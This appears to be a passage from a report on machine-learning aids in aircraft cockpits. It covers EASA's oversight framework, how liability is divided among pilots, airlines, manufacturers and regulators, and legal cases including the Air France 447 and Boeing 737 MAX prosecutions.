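The standard's first edition leaves out human factors, though the committee has set up a group to work on them. A company could follow the whole standard without showing that a pilot would notice the network's mistakes. The company would have to provide that evidence under EASA's guidance or existing cockpit design rules.

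### Too strict or too weak?

Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reports that companies are considering whether EASA's requirements will slow development or put them at a disadvantage. EASA responds that its framework lets low-risk systems advance faster and reserves the strictest checks for critical ones. It's too early to tell how the requirements will affect companies because they haven't been finalized.

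A better argument for loosening the rules is that delay can lead to deaths. If a network could prevent more accidents than it caused, excluding it because nobody can trace how it reaches its outputs would make flying more dangerous. The limit at Level C weakens this argument but doesn't defeat it. Many safety aids could fit within the limit, because losing one leaves the crew no worse off than today. The limit mostly excludes systems that would act when no person could correct them, and nobody yet has enough evidence to show that those systems would have a net benefit.

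The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, thinks the rules could be too weak. It told Halldale that humans must remain the "sole decision-making authority", and that "black box" systems, whose decisions people can't follow, are unsuitable for safety-critical work. The first demand goes further than current practice, since Airbus's hard limits already override pilots' inputs. The second is more persuasive, because although pilots don't need to understand every calculation in an autopilot, its engineers can trace its behaviour, and learning assurance doesn't fully replace that ability.

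The limit at Level C works only if the severity of a failure is rated correctly. A company could argue that bad diversion advice is only a "minor" failure, since the captain makes the decision and will reject it. In the flight-planning experiment, a computer's early recommendation often swayed dispatchers and pilots, so relying on the captain to reject bad advice may be as unsafe as Boeing's assumption about MCAS. Before accepting such a rating, a regulator could require the company to give ordinary crews wrong advice in a simulator, without warning, and count how many follow it.

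## Who is responsible when AI contributes to an accident

Suppose a machine-learning aid recommends diverting to an airport where half the runway is closed. The captain accepts, the aircraft runs off the end and several passengers die. "Who is responsible?" may mean who deserves blame, whom a court can convict, who pays the families, or who has to prevent a similar accident. The answers can differ, since an airline may owe compensation when nobody deserves blame, and a pilot may deserve blame without having committed a crime.

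| | Blame | Criminal guilt | Compensation | Preventing a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | For mistakes a competent pilot could have avoided | Possible, in some countries only for serious negligence | Rarely pays, because the airline answers for its staff | Reports mistakes and retrains |
| Airline | For poor training or ignoring warnings | Possible where a company can commit the offence | Usually pays passengers first | Changes training and procedures |
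| Manufacturer | For unsafe design or withholding information | Possible on the same terms | Pays if a defect or its negligence caused the harm | Corrects the design and informs airlines |
| Regulator | For approving a system without proper checks | Rare | Rare, because the law often protects it | Orders changes or grounds aircraft |

### Who pays the passengers

On most international flights, the Montreal Convention of 1999 determines what an airline owes when an accident on board kills or injures a passenger. The airline must pay for proven losses up to 151,880 special drawing rights (a unit based on several currencies), or a little over $200,000, even if it did nothing wrong. It must also pay for losses above that amount unless it proves that neither the company nor its staff were negligent, or that someone else was solely at fault.

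If a family's loss from the runway accident is $2 million, the airline owes roughly the first $200,000 automatically. To avoid paying the other $1.8 million, it would have to defend the captain's decision as well as its own training. That would be difficult if the captain never looked at the airport notices. The family can claim without first finding out whether the software or the captain made the mistake.

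The Convention doesn't cover claims against manufacturers, so families can also sue them under national law. After an AirAsia Airbus A320 crashed into the Java Sea in 2014, 67 relatives of the victims sought provisional damages from Airbus and Artus, which made an electronic module on the aircraft, according to a judgment of France's Cour de cassation (2018). A company that supplied a cockpit AI could face similar claims. An airline that has compensated passengers can try to recover the money from the manufacturer, unless its contract with the manufacturer prevents this.

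Regulators are much harder to hold liable. In 1984 the US Supreme Court ruled that people could not claim damages from the government over how closely the FAA had chosen to check an aircraft's design.

### Honest mistakes

Under international rules, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, so investigators don't assign blame or liability. Aviation also has a policy called "just culture". EU law defines it as not punishing front-line staff for actions or decisions in keeping with their training and experience, while not tolerating gross negligence, deliberate violations or destructive acts.

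The policy exists because airlines learn about most mistakes from the people who made them. If a pilot accepts bad advice from an AI and nothing goes wrong, the airline may never hear about it unless the pilot reports it. A pilot who has been told that "the human remains accountable" may decide not to report it.

Just culture doesn't prevent prosecutions, because EU countries keep their own criminal law. AI could make prosecution a bigger worry for pilots, because EASA wants AI systems to record data for safety monitoring and accident investigation. Those records might show that a warning was on the screen for 12 seconds before anyone responded. An engineer could use that to improve the warning, but a prosecutor could also use it against the pilot, depending on how well the law protects the data.

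### Does the pilot's accountability stay the same?

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA says that at Level 2 the user has full oversight and "consistently remains accountable for the operations". It considers accountability at Levels 1 and 2 unchanged from current practice.

Legally, the captain is still in command and answers for the flight. But whether a captain deserves blame for an AI's mistake depends on what he or she could have done about it. The captain would need to know what the system was doing, have independent grounds to disagree, and have enough time and the ability to act.

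*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, similarly argues that people can intervene only if they understand when action is needed and have enough control to take it. It warns that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm but unable to do so.

In one hypothetical case, a Level 1B diversion aid recommends an airport with a shortened runway, and the crew has twenty minutes before it must commit to going there. In another, a Level 2A camera system mistakes a light for another aircraft and pushes the nose down to avoid it. There is real traffic below, and the pilots have five seconds to stop the descent.

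| What the pilot needs | Diversion, twenty minutes | Automatic manoeuvre, five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| To know what the system is doing | The recommendation is visible, but missing information may not be | The pitch-down is obvious, but the reason for it may not be |
| Time | Usually enough, unless another problem takes it up | Almost none |
| Independent grounds to disagree | Airport notices, weather reports and a dispatcher | A glance outside, which may be useless at night or in cloud |
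| The ability to act | Choose another airport | Disconnect the system and level off |

In the diversion, EASA's position is reasonable if the airline has given the crew a separate source of information. If the AI and the pilots rely on the same outdated list of runway closures, checking the list will only confirm the mistake. Mitchell and colleagues also note that seeing the AI's choice first makes people more likely to agree with it. A captain who ignored a clear closure notice would deserve some blame, but one who never received the notice would deserve much less.

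During the automatic manoeuvre, the pilot can do little more than press a button. If the pilot needs one second to notice the movement, two to read the alert and look outside, and one to decide, and the aircraft needs one more to respond, that uses all five seconds and leaves no time to recover from surprise. Boeing's assumption that pilots would deal with an unwanted MCAS activation in about four seconds proved wrong in both MAX accidents.

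Pilots also couldn't solve the problem by disconnecting the system whenever they were unsure. If 95 of every 100 such manoeuvres were correct and pilots couldn't tell which, cancelling them all would prevent five mistakes but remove the protection 95 times. An airline would sensibly train its pilots to let the manoeuvre finish, much as the rules require them to follow TCAS. It would then be unfair to blame a pilot for not using the override.

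So moral accountability can change within Levels 1 and 2, and it depends more on the time and information available than on the level. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight from slower kinds, in which engineers study a system's behaviour over many uses and compliance staff enforce the rules. Only the slower kinds could reliably catch a mistake that unfolds in five seconds, because they can find the pattern before the flight. Most of the blame for missing such a pattern should therefore fall on the manufacturer, airline or regulator that had the data.

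In its September 2026 paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask whether people can realistically perform the role a company expects of them in normal and abnormal operations. With the camera system, the pilot cannot realistically perform that role, despite formally keeping the power to override the system.

### Blaming the nearest person

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the danger of a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it. This protects the system's reputation and the companies behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Air France 447 was one of her examples.

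Companies may have a financial interest in who is blamed for an accident. After the Rio-Paris crash, Airbus asked for a new expert report, which in 2014 held the crew responsible. *Crash du Rio-Paris* (Trevidic, 2015) reported that a Paris court had annulled the report at Air France's request because of a procedural error. Air France also had an interest, since blame for its pilots could extend to their training.

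Courts have also convicted pilots who relied on false instrument readings. In August 2005 a Tuninter ATR 72 ran out of fuel near Sicily, and 16 of the 39 people on board died. Mechanics had fitted a fuel gauge made for the smaller ATR 42, which showed much more fuel than the aircraft had. In 2009 an Italian court sentenced both pilots to ten years in prison and also convicted airline managers and maintenance staff. An appeal court later reduced the pilots' sentences.

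The strongest objection to Elish's idea is that the nearest person is sometimes at fault, and calling someone a crumple zone doesn't settle whether they were. After losing their airspeed readings, the crew of Air France 447 held the nose up until the aircraft stalled, but other crews who lost theirs did not. Elish also chose a few striking cases, which can show that this kind of blame occurs but not how often. Her idea is most useful as a reason to find out how much control the pilot had.

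### When nobody seems to be at fault

The philosopher Andreas Matthias worried about the opposite result, in which nobody deserves blame. In a 2004 paper, he argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can control and predict it. A learning machine changes its own rules as it gains experience, so at some point neither its maker nor its user can control or predict what it does. He called this a responsibility gap.

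EASA's current proposals would prevent neural networks in the cockpit from learning in flight, which would remove part of the problem. But even a network with fixed parameters can respond to an unfamiliar runway in a way nobody predicted.

Critics answer that people can be responsible for deciding to use a machine they can't predict. If a company knows it has no test pictures from snowy airports and sells the system for use there, it is to blame for taking that risk, even though it could not have foreseen the exact mistake. This objection deals with most of the gap Matthias described.

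If a company tested its network thoroughly, an airline trained its crews well and a regulator checked the evidence, but a very rare error still kills people, perhaps nobody deserves blame. That can happen with conventional automation too. Investigators never found out why the data unit on Qantas flight 72 failed. When nobody is to blame, families can still be compensated, because the Montreal Convention requires an airline to pay up to a set threshold regardless of fault.

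Even when someone is at fault, AI may make that harder to prove. One company might supply the pictures, another train the network on them, a third build it into the aircraft, and an airline choose the routes. Each could have made a small mistake that seemed harmless to the others.

### How much control is enough?

Campaigners against autonomous weapons popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in the 2010s. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. The first, "tracking", requires a system to respond to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects.

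The reverse-thrust lock in the Lufthansa accident at Warsaw failed the tracking condition because it did not respond to the crew's urgent need to stop. An aid that recommended diversion airports without accounting for their distance from a hospital would fail in a similar way. The airline or manufacturer could meet the tracing condition by naming an engineer who knows the aid's limits and has the authority to withdraw it.

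The strongest objection is that a system could meet both conditions while nobody on the aircraft could stop it. The camera system might respond to all the right reasons, and an engineer in Toulouse might accept responsibility for it, but neither would help a pilot during the five seconds. Supporters can reply that good design is a form of human control, and Airbus's hard limits support that reply to some extent. But the designer has that control, so a company could not use it to argue that the pilot was in control or to blame the pilot when the design failed.

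### Air France 447 in court

The captain and both co-pilots died on Air France 447, so the criminal case was against Airbus and Air France. The investigating judges dismissed it in 2019. According to L'Harmattan, a French publisher, they thought none of the companies' failings was a criminal fault, because the companies had either followed the rules or made choices that the aviation agencies had approved.

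Appeal judges sent the companies to trial anyway. In April 2023 the trial court acquitted them of involuntary manslaughter. According to Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* (2026), the court found that they had been careless and held them liable under civil law, but said nobody had shown a certain causal link between their faults and the crash.

On 21 May 2026 the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) reversed the acquittal and fined each company €225,000, the maximum. It could do so partly because French law allows a company to be convicted of manslaughter for ordinary negligence that contributed only indirectly to a death. A person who contributed indirectly can be convicted only for a more serious fault, so the same mistakes might not have been enough to convict a manager.

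The court's summary, *Les fautes retenues* (2026), lists four faults by Airbus:

- It did not add a cockpit message explaining the cause of the failure, after earlier incidents in which all three speed probes had been affected.
- It did not introduce a suitable stall recovery procedure before the accident. The court's experts thought that the aircraft could still have recovered at 35,000 feet.
- It kept the severity of the probe failure at "major". A rating of "hazardous" would have allowed the aircraft to be grounded.
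- It was slow to pass on what it knew to airlines.

Air France was at fault for failing to train its pilots properly for the situation and for making poor use of reports from crews who had the same icing problem in 2008 and 2009.

The presiding judge said the trial court had ignored the chain of causes that led to the pilots' actions. The appeal court rejected Airbus's argument that only the pilots' mistakes had caused the crash. According to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026), the court called the companies "solely and entirely responsible". This is easier to accept as a finding that the pilots' mistakes did not excuse the companies than as an account of why the aircraft crashed, because the pilots' control inputs caused the stall.

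The court's finding on training is well supported, because neither co-pilot had practised for unreliable airspeed at cruising altitude. Its finding on the missing message is less convincing, because the crew soon noticed that the speed readings had gone but still did not follow the right procedure. A message might still have helped.

The conviction is not final. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, which reviews points of law, saying the ruling contradicted the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal. Air France said it would appeal too. A lawyer for the families, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026), could not rule out another full trial.

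If the ruling stands, a manufacturer in France could not rely on regulatory approval alone as a defence, and its own severity ratings could become evidence against it. A company that sold a diversion aid, rated bad advice as a "minor" failure and then ignored reports that crews were following such advice would be in much the same position as Airbus. An airline would risk liability if it used the aid without training crews to challenge its advice.

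The ruling makes it harder for companies to blame an accident solely on human error. The French pilots' union, SNPL, welcomed it for this reason in *Crash du vol AF447*. But a court could still convict surviving pilots as well as the companies.

The fines amounted to a few minutes of revenue, too little to deter either company. The aviation industry also made changes without waiting for the verdict. The BEA's final report, published 14 years before the conviction, already listed measures taken by Airbus, Air France and EASA.

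### The criminal cases over the 737 MAX

In January 2021 American prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, rather than manslaughter, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the FAA about MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility and entered a deferred prosecution agreement, which let it avoid trial by paying money and improving its compliance.

In May 2024 the Department of Justice said that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an effective programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. On 29 May 2025 the department made a new agreement not to prosecute, and the court dismissed the charge on 6 November, according to the department's *United States v. Boeing Company*.

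The new agreement required Boeing to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures, and let it choose its own compliance consultant (Fortune, 2025). Judge Reed O'Connor said he had no authority to reject the deal, though he thought it failed "to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public" (Insurance Journal, 2026).

The families of the victims challenged both agreements and lost in the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). The court held that the first agreement no longer bound anyone and that the court had no power to review the reasons for dismissing the charge. In 2023 it had told the families that a challenge was premature. Their lawyer complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that it was now too late. In May 2026 the court refused to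 rehear the case, as Curley (2026) reported in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*.

The only individual prosecutors charged over the MAX was Mark Forkner, a former Boeing chief technical pilot who had dealt with the FAA about pilot training. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had not told him about important changes to MCAS and that he was a scapegoat. A jury acquitted him of fraud in March 2022. A manufacturer's employee, like a pilot, can be a crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, though Forkner's acquittal doesn't prove that he was one.

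The Fifth Circuit wrote that the crashes "were caused by pilots' unfamiliarity" with Boeing's changes to MCAS. This leaves out the faulty sensor readings and the design that let MCAS act on them. It also leaves out the main reason the pilots were unfamiliar with the changes, which is that Boeing had kept MCAS out of their training.

Responsibility was clearer in civil law. In November 2021 Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families of the victims of the Ethiopian Airlines crash and agreed not to blame the pilots or the airline. In return, the families gave up claims for punitive damages.

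For companies that make cockpit AI, the American case mainly shows the danger of misleading the regulator. A company that told the FAA it was relying on pilots to catch errors within four seconds would not be committing this kind of fraud, even if the assumption was bad. The French case is a greater threat to a company that is honest but careless. Neither case shows how a court would treat pilots who survived an accident after following an AI's bad advice.

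### What the EU's new product law changes

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will strengthen the position of families who sue a manufacturer. It replaces a directive from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under both directives, a manufacturer has to compensate people harmed by a defective product even if it wasn't negligent.

| | 1985 directive | New directive |
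|---|---|---|
| Software | Unclear whether it counts as a product by itself | Counts as a product, including AI |
| Updates | Mostly judges the product as first sold | Covers defects from updates, or from missing safety updates, under the manufacturer's control |
| Evidence | The injured person has to find it, under national rules | A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence |
| Complex products | The injured person has to prove the defect and its effect | A court can presume either or both if proof is excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right |

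These changes matter for neural networks because a family could hardly show on its own which numbers in a network led to a bad recommendation. The family could ask the court to order the company to disclose its test results. If a defect was still excessively difficult to prove, the family could show that one was likely and ask the court to presume it. The company could then try to disprove it.

The developer of defective software can be liable along with the manufacturer that built it into the aircraft. The new directive, like the old one, doesn't let these companies pay an injured passenger less because someone else, such as the captain, also made a mistake. This limits how far they can shift the blame for a system's failure onto the pilot in compensation claims, though not in the press or a criminal court.

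The directive covers harm to people and some private property, so an airline can't use it to recover the cost of a wrecked aircraft. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when the product was under its control, unless the country has removed that defence. Companies may try to use this defence for neural network errors that no test could have found. Courts will have to decide whether it excuses a company that knew its tests could miss such errors.

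An aircraft sold in 2020 will generally stay under the old law, but if an airline adds a new AI aid to it in 2028, the aid should come under the new one. The EU also considered a separate directive to help people prove fault in AI cases, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

### What is unsettled at Level 3

EASA wrote in 2024 that giving an AI full authority at Level 3 would need "specific considerations" about accountability. In September 2026, its list of questions for authorities to ask still included who remains responsible under advanced automation.

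Compensating passengers is the easiest part of assigning responsibility. The airline would owe them money under the Montreal Convention whether the pilot was on board, on the ground or replaced by software, and families could still sue the manufacturer.

It's harder to say who would be in command. Suppose one person on the ground supervises ten aircraft at Level 3A, and two send alerts at once. The supervisor deals with one and the other crashes. Existing law makes the pilot in command responsible for a flight, but it would be unreasonable to expect one person to give two emergencies full attention. Lawmakers could make the supervisor pilot in command of all ten aircraft, but that would create a moral crumple zone unless they also limited how many aircraft one person may supervise.

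*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes "delegated oversight", in which a second system would replace the human supervisor. If both systems failed, a court could not usefully fine or imprison either of them, so it would have to look at the people and companies that designed, approved and used them. Current rules don't cover how to divide the blame among them.
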